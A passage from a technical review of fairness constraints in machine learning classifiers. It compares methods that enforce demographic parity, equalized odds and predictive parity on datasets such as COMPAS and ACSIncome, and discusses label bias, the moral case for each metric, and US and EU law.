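1. Train an ordinary model that gives each person a probability. They used a small neural network that knows each person's group, and trained it on 30% of the data.
2. On another 35%, plot each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. This plot is called a ROC curve. With random choices between thresholds, the points that a group can reach form a region without dents.
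3. Pick one point in each group's region so that accuracy is as high as the tolerances allow. Predictive parity keeps this from being a linear program, so the method fixes the share of selected people who should be truly positive, solves the linear program that remains, and repeats this for 1,000 values of that share.
4. Build a classifier with the chosen rates by moving each group's threshold and, where thresholds alone cannot reach the point, giving random labels to as few people as possible.

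If no point meets the tolerances, the program loosens all of them by the smallest common factor that works and reports that factor.

They tested the result on the remaining 35% and repeated everything with 50 random seeds. The table compares it with a linear post-processing method by Ruicheng Xian and Han Zhao, which enforces one metric at a time. All tolerances are 0.05.

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Difference in true positive rates | Difference in false positive rates | Predictive parity gap |
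|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS, Black and white defendants** | | | | | |
| No constraint | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Demographic parity only | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Equalized odds only | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| All three, ROCF | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| **ACSIncome, men and women** | | | | | |
| No constraint | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
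| Demographic parity only | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Equalized odds only | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| All three, ROCF | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| **ACSIncome, five racial groups** | | | | | |
| No constraint | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Demographic parity only | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Equalized odds only | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
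| All three, ROCF | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

ROCF's accuracy is close to the best achievable by post-processing this model. When Jiang and Dobriban used the program to choose the error rates on the test data itself, accuracy was 0.62 on COMPAS and unchanged on ACSIncome.

Most of the accuracy loss comes from predictive parity. With two groups, enforcing demographic parity alone also reduces both error-rate differences to 0.04 or less. Jiang and Dobriban did not run ROCF with only demographic parity and equalized odds. But on ACSIncome, the classifier for men and women in the second row already meets both with an accuracy of 0.78, so a good method for the pair should lose no more than about one percentage point of accuracy there.

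Enforcing predictive parity reduces accuracy substantially because it depends on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. The group with the lower base rate needs a higher ratio, while equalized odds keeps each rate similar across groups. A difference of 0.05 changes the ratio far more when the rates are low. For example, false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.05 differ by a factor of two, but 0.40 and 0.35 differ by a factor of only about 1.14. The program can therefore satisfy all three criteria by selecting fewer people in both groups, which probably causes the loss of accuracy.

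Enforcing some metrics can worsen those left out. In another test on the five racial groups, Jiang and Dobriban enforced equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal shares of actual positives among people classified as negative, each within 0.10. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.24 to 0.48, and the difference in false positive rates rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

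Two of the paper's summary figures make ROCF look better than it is. The paper counts a tolerance as met if the average gap is within two standard deviations of 0.05, so a method with more variable results passes more easily. An older method passes on COMPAS with a demographic parity gap of 0.05 ± 0.17. The paper also reports that ROCF changes only 2% to 6% of labels, but this counts only the random changes in step 4, not the labels that change because a threshold moved, which is why Xian and Zhao's method scores zero.

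### Base rates and tolerances set the price

The earlier bound on the signal (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) explains why demographic parity and equalized odds hardly conflict here. If the demographic parity gap and both error-rate differences can each be as large as 0.05, the signal can be at most 0.10 divided by the difference in base rates. The next table applies this bound to the base rates that Matsui Smola and Smola measured.

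| | Adult, men and women | COMPAS, Black and white defendants | ACSIncome, California, white and non-white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in base rates | 0.199 | 0.132 | 0.086 |
| Highest signal with tolerances of 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.76 | no limit |
| Highest signal with tolerances of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Strongest signal found under exact equalized odds | 0.633 | 0.306 | 0.636 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, the limit on COMPAS is more than twice the signal that the data can support, and ACSIncome has no limit, so the developer has to give up signal only on Adult. At 0.01, the metrics conflict on all three datasets, and severely on Adult and ACSIncome. A reported loss of one point of accuracy from enforcing both metrics therefore depends on the tolerance and the dataset at least as much as on the method.

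Boubekraoui and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Enforcing demographic parity alone also narrowed the difference in true positive rates on COMPAS but widened it on Adult.

### Moving people between score bins

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier attempt to enforce the same three metrics. Its method, MFOpt, sorts a model's scores into bins and chooses, for each group, the probability of moving a person from each bin to each other bin. It finds these probabilities with an integer program (an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers) that changes the scores as little as possible while keeping the groups similar in every bin.

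Hsu and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random person whose true label is positive above a random person whose true label is negative. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In one comparison, MFOpt reduced the demographic parity violation from 0.0117 to 0.0088 and the equalized odds violation from 0.0266 to 0.0167, while AUC stayed at 0.747. In the other, it at least halved both violations and lowered AUC from 0.832 to 0.831, though the predictive parity violation rose slightly. They conclude that trade-offs between fairness definitions can be negligible.

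That conclusion depends on the measure of violation, which is the largest difference between the groups in any single bin. With 20 equal bins, each bin holds about 5% of people, so even a very unfair model has small differences in each bin, and these can add up. If the fraction of group A that falls in each of the top ten bins is 0.0117 higher than the fraction of group B, a threshold in the middle gives a demographic parity gap of 0.117. After MFOpt's correction, the gap could still be 0.088. Small violations in every bin therefore don't contradict the impossibility result, and they aren't comparable with the gaps in other papers.

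Hsu and colleagues also found that a weak optimiser can make fairness constraints seem to hurt prediction more than they do. When they solved the same constrained problem on COMPAS, integer programming gave an AUC of 0.74, while a standard solver that looks only for a local optimum gave 0.51. Because 0.51 is close to chance, someone who had tried only the local solver could have wrongly concluded that fairness makes prediction impossible on this data.

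### Learning the weights from past decisions

In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) train a classifier to beat a set of past decisions on four measures at once: error, demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. For each measure, the training loss grows whenever the classifier fails to beat a past set of decisions by a margin. The algorithm learns the weight of each measure along with the model, so the weights don't have to be chosen by hand.

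Memarrast and colleagues produced the reference decisions by running existing fairness methods on 50 random halves of the training data, so no human made any of them. How the decisions were produced affects the learned weights. On Adult, where they came from a method that enforces demographic parity, the learned weight was 35.9 for demographic parity and 6.5 for equalized odds. The reference decisions were already good at demographic parity, so beating them took a high weight. A company that trained on its own past decisions would get weights shaped by those decisions, whether or not anyone had intended those weights.

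The next table gives test results when the past decisions had no added noise. The equalized odds column uses the larger of the two differences. The last two methods change training and enforce one metric each.

| | Adult: error | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | COMPAS: error | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memarrast and colleagues | 0.211 | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.367 | 0.041 | 0.125 |
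| MFOpt | 0.196 | 0.063 | 0.078 | 0.435 | 0.006 | 0.070 |
| Post-processing, demographic parity | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 0.346 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Post-processing, equalized odds | 0.214 | 0.119 | 0.007 | 0.363 | 0.041 | 0.060 |
| In-processing, demographic parity | 0.281 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.468 | 0.000 | 0.071 |
| In-processing, equalized odds | 0.254 | 0.154 | 0.030 | 0.451 | 0.103 | 0.029 |

On Adult, both gaps are nearly closed and the error is no higher than that of simple post-processing. But gaps that small limit the signal to (0.026 + 0.007) / 0.199, or about 0.16, so at the reported error the classifier must have found fewer than one in five of the people who earn more than $50,000. Its error is still low because only about a quarter of people in the dataset earn that much. Such a model would be of little use to a bank, which the error rate alone doesn't show.

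On COMPAS, post-processing for demographic parity alone had lower error and smaller gaps on both metrics than the new method. Like the new method, both simple post-processing methods beat every past decision on all four measures. The new method had a clear advantage on Adult, but on COMPAS it had one only after Memarrast and colleagues added noise to the data behind the past decisions.

The papers contradict each other on MFOpt. Jiang and Dobriban measured a demographic parity gap of 0.26 for it on COMPAS, hardly less than with no constraint, while Memarrast and colleagues measured 0.006. Differences in base rates or tolerances cannot explain this, since both used COMPAS with race as the attribute and Jiang and Dobriban found the same 0.26 on the data used to fit the method. The solver's moving probabilities did not always add up to 1, so Jiang and Dobriban rescaled them, which can undo the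 constraints. The fault may lie in the original paper by Hsu and colleagues, where a printed formula makes the probabilities of moving into each bin add up to 1, although the text describes moves out of it. Memarrast and colleagues describe MFOpt as minimising a weighted sum of prediction loss and gaps, which is not the program that Hsu and colleagues published. The two teams probably tested different procedures under one name, so neither number reliably shows how the original method performs.

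### Penalties in clinical models

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) ran one of the largest early tests of fairness penalties, though they applied each metric separately. They used three databases of US patients, ranging from 26,170 to about 8 million people, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute, they trained neural networks with penalties for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. Each penalty compared either mean scores or whole score distributions, and they tried ten values of the penalty weight λ from 0.001 to 10.

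With few exceptions, raising λ for equalized odds or equal opportunity steadily lowered performance for every group. Some demographic parity penalties lowered performance as much, some changed it little, and a few improved it for one group. For readmission, the AUC for Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69 at λ = 3.6, but that improvement may be chance because the test set contained only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted.

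Pfohl and colleagues imposed a stricter form of equalized odds and measured performance differently, so their results don't necessarily contradict the small performance loss from equalized odds on COMPAS and ACSIncome. Their equalized odds penalties push the groups' score distributions together among people with the same outcome. Full equality means the same ROC curve for every group, so the model has to get worse at predicting the easier groups unless it can improve on the harder ones. Demographic parity can avoid this loss because AUC within a group depends only on how the model ranks that group's members, and a model that uses group membership can shift a whole group's scores without changing their ranking. The shift would still change who is above a fixed threshold, so the experiment does not show that demographic parity has little effect on the accuracy of yes/no decisions.

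Penalising one metric also had inconsistent effects on the others. For death in hospital in the Stanford database, penalising equal opportunity increased the demographic parity violation for all three attributes. For readmission by age, it cut that violation from 0.041 to 0.001 but greatly reduced performance in every age group, as would be expected if the model had moved towards guessing.

A higher λ also did not always narrow the gap it targeted. For readmission by sex in the same database, the equal opportunity violation was 0.0056 without a penalty and 0.0069 at λ = 10. Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal with their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty on Adult, so a developer should search over values of λ rather than assume that raising it will narrow the gap. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that explicit constraints might have produced milder trade-offs than their penalties did.

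### One constraint at a time across eight evaluations

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which gives each group its own threshold. The eight evaluations used data about crime, income, law school (the same data twice), consumer loans, farm loans, health and education. Narla applied demographic parity and equalized odds separately, so the study doesn't directly test joint enforcement, but it shows that a measured gap can easily be misleading.

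The constraint reduced the demographic parity gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and evaluation that began with a gap above 0.2, and widened it in the other five. Narla traced all five failures to measurement.

Four of them came from tiny groups, which can easily have the highest or lowest selection rate. The COMPAS test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The selection rate for a group of one is either 0 or 1, so a single prediction can determine the gap for the whole dataset. With logistic regression, the constraint appeared to widen the gap from 0.545 to 0.714, but among groups with at least 30 test records, it narrowed the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. The equalized odds gap of one unconstrained model fell from 1.000 to 0.296 when Narla left out the small groups.

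The fifth failure, a random forest on student grades, came from choosing thresholds on the training data. A random forest can classify its training examples almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores on new people. The gap on test data rose from 0.235 to 0.363 with thresholds chosen on the training data, but fell to 0.007 when they were chosen on a held-out quarter of that data. Any method that tunes thresholds or weights after fitting a flexible model needs data that was not used to fit the model.

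Narla also reports that the constraint widened the gap in three of the four cases that began below 0.05, and advises developers to check the initial gap before intervening. This evidence is weaker because a gap near zero has little room to shrink, so random variation alone will tend to raise it, and Narla reports no spread across repeated splits. Adding the constraint also changed how thresholds were chosen. The unconstrained models use the usual threshold of 0.5, while ThresholdOptimizer maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on truly positive people and on truly negative people. For rare outcomes, maximising balanced accuracy makes a classifier predict positives much more often, even without a fairness constraint. On farm loans, the share of borrowers one model predicted would default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19% in every group, and the gap between groups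 rose from 0.009 to 0.031.

The same change inflates the measured loss of accuracy. On the law school data, the demographic parity constraint seems to have lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, compared with one point in Jiang and Dobriban's tests on other data. Narla acknowledges that separating the effect of this change from that of the constraint would take an unconstrained model that also maximises balanced accuracy, which the study did not include.

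### In-processing against simple post-processing

A developer who has good probability estimates and can use group membership when making decisions can apply the threshold rules described earlier as post-processing, and doesn't need to change the training. Changing the training can help when the developer can't use group membership when making decisions, or when the base model is too simple to estimate the probabilities well.

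A recent benchmark, *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), is consistent with this, though in an unusual setting. It compared pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing on Adult, COMPAS, ACSIncome data for Utah and simulated data, with three kinds of classifier. It focused on models trained on artificial records made with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that the records reveal little about any one person. On those records, two post-processing methods most often gave the best balance of fairness and performance, one for equalized odds and one that changes only the labels of people near the threshold. Reweighting the training examples reliably improved fairness but often reduced performance. In-processing methods, exponentiated gradient in particular, stayed close to an ordinary model's performance but reduced the gaps less.

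The ranking may not hold for real records, because the noise distorts the links among group, features and label. A method trained to meet a fairness constraint on distorted data may not meet it on real people's data. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on real records, exponentiated gradient did at least as well as post-processing.

The line between the two approaches is also less sharp than it seems. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, describe FRAPPÉ, a method by Alexandru Tifrea and colleagues that applies an in-processing penalty to a finished model. The model stays fixed, and the algorithm learns a small correction to its output that minimises

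change from the original predictions + λ × fairness penalty

Zhao and Ng instead use the same objective to learn a weighted average of the finished model and a simpler one. Neither method needs to know a person's group when making a decision, which removes one of the main objections to group thresholds. The fairness penalty could be a weighted sum of the demographic parity and equalized odds penalties, although Zhao and Ng's classification tests used demographic parity alone. A developer could then try both methods with the same penalty and α to see whether retraining the whole model is worth it.

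### How to compare methods fairly

Both methods in a comparison should start from the same model. Hsu and colleagues found an AUC of 0.747 for MFOpt applied to a random forest and 0.662 for an in-processing method built on logistic regression. The random forest already had an AUC of 0.747 before they applied MFOpt, so the difference mostly reflects the choice of model.

Methods should also be compared at equal gaps. In the results on Adult above, MFOpt had a lower error than Memarrast and colleagues' method, 0.196 against 0.211, but larger gaps on both metrics, so neither is better on all three measures. The simplest way to compare them fairly is to run each method at many tolerances or weights, keep only the models whose two gaps are below the same limits on held-out data, and compare the most accurate model from each. Both gaps have to match because a method that looks better at a demographic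 parity gap of 0.05 may have error rates that differ twice as much between groups as the other method's.

One baseline is the method described earlier that keeps a classifier's labels for a random share of people and labels everyone else negative, which multiplies every gap by that share. A method that cannot beat this baseline has only made the classifier less informative. On Adult, post-processing for equalized odds had an error of 0.214 and a demographic parity gap of 0.119. Keeping 22% of its labels would cut the gap to 0.026 and give an error of about 0.24. Memarrast and colleagues' method had an error of 0.211 at the same gap, so it beat the baseline, even though it finds few high earners.

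Error or accuracy alone would not reveal such a weak classifier, so a report should also give each group's selection, true positive and false positive rates. On Narla's consumer loan data, one unconstrained model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The demographic parity constraint made the rates almost equal, with a ratio of 0.97, but it did so by raising predicted defaults from less than 4% to about 40% of borrowers in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

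A difference between methods is worth discussing only if it is large compared with the spread across random splits. In Jiang and Dobriban's 50 runs, the demographic parity gap of a constrained model typically had a standard deviation of about 0.03 on COMPAS, where the test set has fewer than 2,000 people, and 0.01 or less on ACSIncome. Memarrast and colleagues report no spread, so the difference between their COMPAS gaps of 0.041 and 0.010 for two methods could be due to chance. A researcher needs a dataset much larger than COMPAS, or many splits with the methods compared on each one, to tell apart two methods whose gaps differ by 0.01.

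## What the mixing weight assumes about the labels, and who should set it

All the accuracy figures so far count a prediction as correct when it matches the recorded label. Equalized odds also depends on these labels, but demographic parity does not. The mixing weight α therefore reflects both how far the developer trusts the labels and what the developer thinks the groups are owed even if the labels are right.

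### The case for equalized odds

The argument for equalized odds has three premises:

1. The recorded label measures what the decision ought to depend on.
2. People with the same label have the same claim to a good decision.
3. Wrong decisions are the main harm, so they should be equally common in every group.

The first premise is often untested. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), on applying fairness methods to working products, notes that researchers commonly admit that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. One objection to the second premise is that an accurate label can still reflect an injustice. If a woman misses loan payments because she is raising children alone, her record is correct, but she may not be responsible for the circumstances behind it.

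One objection to the third premise is that equal error rates can have unequal consequences. Suppose a bank lends to everyone, which satisfies both metrics exactly. If repaying a loan is worth +1 to the borrower and defaulting −1, then with the base rates of the two-group example, the average borrower breaks even in group A and loses 0.4 in group B. Fadina and Schmidt (2024) develop this objection in *When fairness metrics fail*, using a college where the protected group's completion rate is 20 percentage points lower than the other group's. If the college admits 80% of each group and finishing is worth 170,000 in money, members of the protected group gain 27,200 less on average, although demographic parity holds. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that whether a tolerance is safe depends on what is at stake. For example, a gap of 0.02 matters more in a mortgage decision than in a decision about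 a discount.

### Three defences of demographic parity

People defend demographic parity because they distrust the labels, believe the groups are alike in the ways that matter, or want to share a benefit evenly. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) examine these arguments in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. They start from a framework by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues that separates people's real abilities from measurements of those abilities.

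Distrust of the measurements justifies equal selection rates only if the groups' real abilities are also assumed to be equal. If half of a recorded difference is real, removing the bias leaves that half in place. A developer can rarely check whether real abilities are equal, because the measurements are the only evidence available.

Hertweck and colleagues therefore consider a weaker premise, that the groups have equal potential at birth and unjust circumstances later make their abilities differ. Whether a circumstance is unjust depends on one's theory of justice. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality for which people are not responsible. Others accept some inherited advantages, such as having parents who read bedtime stories.

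Even when everyone agrees that a difference in rates comes from injustice, equalizing the rates can be the wrong remedy. In one example, poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their babies develop a severe disorder. A prenatal therapy cures it but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. Equalizing treatment rates would mean withholding the cure from some babies who need it or giving healthy ones migraines, and nobody would benefit. Treating babies according to the test satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity, and it seems hard to object to.

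Their other case supports equal selection rates without any bias or injustice. After a flood, rescue drones save more people per flight in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so a system that maximises lives saved makes city dwellers perhaps ten times as likely to be rescued. If one ethnic group lives mostly in the suburbs, its members are very unlikely to be saved. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, but they accept that the number of lives saved also matters and favour a compromise. They consider this case less conclusive than the first, but it shows that someone can want more equal selection rates while trusting the data completely.

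### When accuracy falls on paper and rises in fact

Biased labels change what a loss of accuracy means. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of them qualified, and a signal is positive for 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in both groups. In group B, past assessors recorded 200 randomly chosen qualified people as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 0.50 and 0.30, as in the two-group example, but the signal is positive for 500 people in group B instead of the 380 in that example.

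Of those 500 people, 400 are qualified but only 240 have a positive record. Judged by the records, selecting them would be wrong more often than right, so the classifier that best fits the records rejects everyone in group B. The table shows the classifier that is most accurate on the records under each requirement.

| Requirement, checked on the records | Resulting classifier | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
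|---|---|---|---|
| None | Follows the signal in A, rejects all of B | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Demographic parity, or equal opportunity | Follows the signal in both groups | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Equalized odds | Follows the signal in B, makes extra errors in A | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Rejects everyone | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Demographic parity raises true accuracy by 15 percentage points, although accuracy measured against the recorded labels falls by one point. Equalized odds does worse because the 160 qualified people in group B with a positive signal but a negative record count as false positives. They raise the group's measured false positive rate to 0.37, so the classifier has to accept more unqualified people in group A to match it. Requiring both exactly is the worst choice because the mislabelling created the difference in base rates that makes them incompatible.

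The developer cannot tell from the dataset whether the records are biased in this way. If the records were correct, the data would look the same, and demographic parity would lower true accuracy by one point. A developer who cares only about true accuracy should prefer demographic parity if there is more than a 1 in 16 chance that the records have this bias.

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) calls it contradictory to admit that labels are biased and then measure accuracy against them. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove that there are always ideal distributions on which the best fair classifier is also the most accurate, even if it looks inaccurate on the given data. But such a distribution may not be the real one, so a developer needs separate evidence of label bias before dismissing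 an accuracy loss as an illusion.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used records of 856 school pupils that contain both people's predictions of each pupil's results and the actual results. They trained models on the predictions, which they assume are more biased. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against those predictions but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The sample is small, and actual results can still reflect unequal schooling. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) also found that a fair policy looked worse on substitute labels but did about as well as others on the true objective.

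### Which metrics survive which errors

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when training on biased data with a fairness constraint recovers the classifier that is best on the true data. They assume that this classifier selects the same share of both groups and makes random errors at the same rate in both, so the groups' true base rates are equal. The biased data are missing some members of group B, dropped at random at a rate that depends on their true label, and some of the remaining qualified members have a negative label.

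Let r be group B's share of the population, e the true error rate of the best classifier, k₊ and k₋ the shares of group B's truly positive and truly negative members who stay in the data, and v the share of those positives with a wrong label. Training with equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r × [(1 − e) × k₊ × (1 − 2v) − e × k₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r × [(1 − e) × k₋ − e × k₊ × (1 − 2v)] > 0

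If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone looks better on the biased data, and if the second fails, accepting everyone looks better. In the case above, r is 0.5, e is 0.2, v is 0.4 and nobody is missing, so the left sides are 0.28 and 0.68 and recovery succeeds. When group B is at most a quarter of the population and e is below one third, both conditions hold however severe the bias is, because group A's reliable data outweigh group B's.

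Blum and Stangl are right to dismiss demographic parity as a way to recover from missing people. If the best classifier selects half of each group in reality, but half of group B's qualified members are missing from the data, it selects only a third of group B in the data and fails the check. They also dismiss demographic parity for mislabelling, but mislabelling does not change whom a classifier selects, so the classifier gets the same result on biased and true labels. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) prove this for mislabelled members of the disadvantaged group in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, and *How to be fair?* (2024) reports the same difference between label bias and selection bias.

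*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extends the result to errors that are more common for some people than others. It also gives conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier. Blum and Stangl's counterexample satisfies those conditions, so the conditions cannot be right when qualified people are missing from the data, unless the developer measures selection rates on the full population.

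The next table shows which comparisons a developer can still trust if the errors are random among people with the same true label.

| Error in the data | Selection rates | True positive rates | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified members of B recorded as unqualified | Reliable | Reliable | Distorted |
| Unqualified members of A recorded as qualified | Reliable | Distorted | Reliable |
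| Qualified members of B missing | Distorted | Reliable | Reliable |

Equalized odds requires both of the last two columns, so it still works when people are missing from the data, but not under either kind of mislabelling. Suspected mislabelling is therefore a reason to raise α, and a suspicion that people are missing is a reason to lower it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which label bias damaged fairness considerably more than underrepresentation did, mainly by changing the disadvantaged group's true positive rate.

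Real errors are unlikely to be random. A prejudiced assessor may reject borderline candidates and accept outstanding ones, and then even the true positive rates in the first row are unreliable. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that such simple models do not capture historical bias. In simulations from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), demographic parity lowered accuracy slightly when historical bias affected one feature and considerably when it affected another. The theory also assumes equal true base rates, so it is not evidence that the groups are alike.

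### Correcting the data instead of the classifier

A developer who believes the labels are biased can try to correct them directly. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) reweights the examples to approximate training on the unknown unbiased labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) has the developer write down the assumed source of the bias as a probabilistic model, which lets others see and dispute the assumption.

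Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, go further and adjust both features and labels to approximate a world in which the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. One of their two methods, warping, works roughly like this:

1. Draw a diagram of which variables influence which, starting from the sensitive attribute.
2. For each variable that the attribute influences, find each person's rank within the protected group.
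3. Replace the person's value with the value at the same rank in the other group.

The other method, fairadapt, also uses ranks but estimates them with a kind of random forest. Leininger and colleagues tested both on 83,808 housing loan applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Banks had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants.

| | Original data | After fairadapt | After warping |
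|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.191 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Difference in true positive rates | 0.177 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 0.160 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.109 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| AUC | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

The conflict disappears because the adjustment makes the base rates equal by assumption. Leininger and colleagues count every effect of race on approval as unfair, including effects that pass through debt or loan size, although their framework allows exceptions. They also measure AUC against the adjusted labels, so this AUC does not show how well the model would predict actual repayment, which the data do not record.

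The original model was also far from the point where the metrics conflict. If White applicants had the higher rate on each measure, then by the identity for selection rates, the difference in base rates accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.191 gap. The rest came from unequal error rates, which an ordinary equalized odds constraint could have reduced without adjusting the data.

### A hedge, or a blend that nobody holds?

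Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue for keeping fairness metrics even when they conflict. They draw on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that human values can be incompatible without any being mistaken. If each metric expresses what some people mean by fairness, dropping one leaves out those people's view. Dai and Xiao add that training for several goals makes a model less likely to exploit the quirks of one measure, though their evidence for this comes mostly from other tasks, such as image analysis.

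The opposing argument is that a compromise can fail everyone. People who trust the labels think a demographic parity penalty makes the model reject qualified people, while those who think the labels record discrimination believe an equalized odds penalty preserves it. A model trained at α = 0.5 may do some of each, which neither group would have chosen.

Holden-Sim, Leech and Aitchison (2020) show in *Legally grounded fairness objectives* that either side can be right, depending on the costs. They propose weighting each metric by the probability that a court would prefer it, and pricing each disputed decision at the damages the court would award. On COMPAS, their method cut the demographic parity gap from 0.236 to 0.029 and the difference in false positive rates from 0.162 to 0.033, while accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.7% and the predictive parity gap rose from 0.062 to 0.154. They had no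 real estimates of courts' preferences, and their printed algorithm gives all metrics equal weight. In a further test with predictive parity and false positive rates, they varied which kind of changed decision was costly. A compromise did less harm than satisfying either metric alone under one set of costs, and more harm under the opposite set.

Mixing penalties is a clumsy hedge if the developer is unsure about the facts. In the mislabelling case, a developer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the records are biased can average the two estimates for people in group B with a positive signal. They are qualified with probability 0.80 under one assumption and 0.48 under the other, so 0.64 overall. The most accurate decision is to select them, and this requires no fairness penalty. A compromise is reasonable if the developer instead holds two conflicting values, as in the flood case, or has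 to settle a dispute between people who hold different ones, because no correction of the data will remove the conflict.

### What the law asks for

The four-fifths rule on selection rates comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. It is only a rule of thumb, but Hertweck and colleagues cite research by Manish Raghavan and colleagues showing that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard limit. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended unequal effects, known as disparate impact, and the 2026 proposal described earlier would rescind the guidelines.

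Even after the guidelines are withdrawn, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as Congress amended it in 1991, still prohibits hiring practices with a disparate impact unless the employer shows that they are job-related and necessary for the business. Workers can sue without the agency's support. The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests by race or sex. Many of the methods described earlier set a separate threshold for each group, so a US employer could break the law by using them to pass the four-fifths test.

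EU equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. They don't set a numerical limit or name a metric. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination and to take steps against them, but it doesn't define an acceptable gap either. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

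None of these laws requires equalized odds, so a developer who gives it a large weight is making a moral or technical choice. The closest provision is in the 1978 guidelines, under which a test may be unfair if one group scores lower without performing worse on the job. Error rates can still matter as evidence, for instance when an employer has to show that a test predicts performance equally well for everyone.

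### Choosing the weight in practice

Few people can say whether they want α = 0.3 or α = 0.6, and the effect of either value depends on how the penalties are scaled, so it is easier to ask them about outcomes.

One way to set the mixing weight is to show stakeholders the whole Pareto front, with each model's effects given as numbers of people instead of rates. In the two-group example, the first and last models on the front differ in whether 120 people in group A, 96 of them qualified, lose their positive label. But the stakeholders consulted may not include the people who would be wrongly rejected.

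Another option is to agree on tolerances first and let the training algorithm find the weights. Dai and Xiao recommend this, along with a written record of what each metric measures, which values it reflects and whom it leaves out. Evidence about the labels can inform the demographic parity tolerance. If an audit suggests that the true base rates differ by 0.10, and the classifier's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 0.6, equal treatment of equally qualified people would produce a demographic parity gap of 0.06. Justifying a stricter tolerance then requires one of the other two defences of demographic parity.

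Stakeholders can also rank their goals and satisfy them in order. Accuracy has to rank high enough to set a minimum, because a developer who puts both fairness metrics first will reject everyone. Suppose accuracy in the two-group example must be at least 0.78. If exact equalized odds comes next, the smallest possible demographic parity gap is 0.108. If minimizing the demographic parity gap comes next instead, that gap falls to 0.053, but the equalized odds gap rises to 0.133.

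There is little evidence on how people make these choices. Dai and Xiao cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which child welfare workers helped define fairness criteria and disagreed substantially about what was ethical. They also cite two projects that built interactive tools for exploring trade-offs, but they leave how people weigh conflicting metrics to future studies. In the small surveys about credit decisions described earlier, lay people were asked which metric they preferred, not how much of one they would give up for another.

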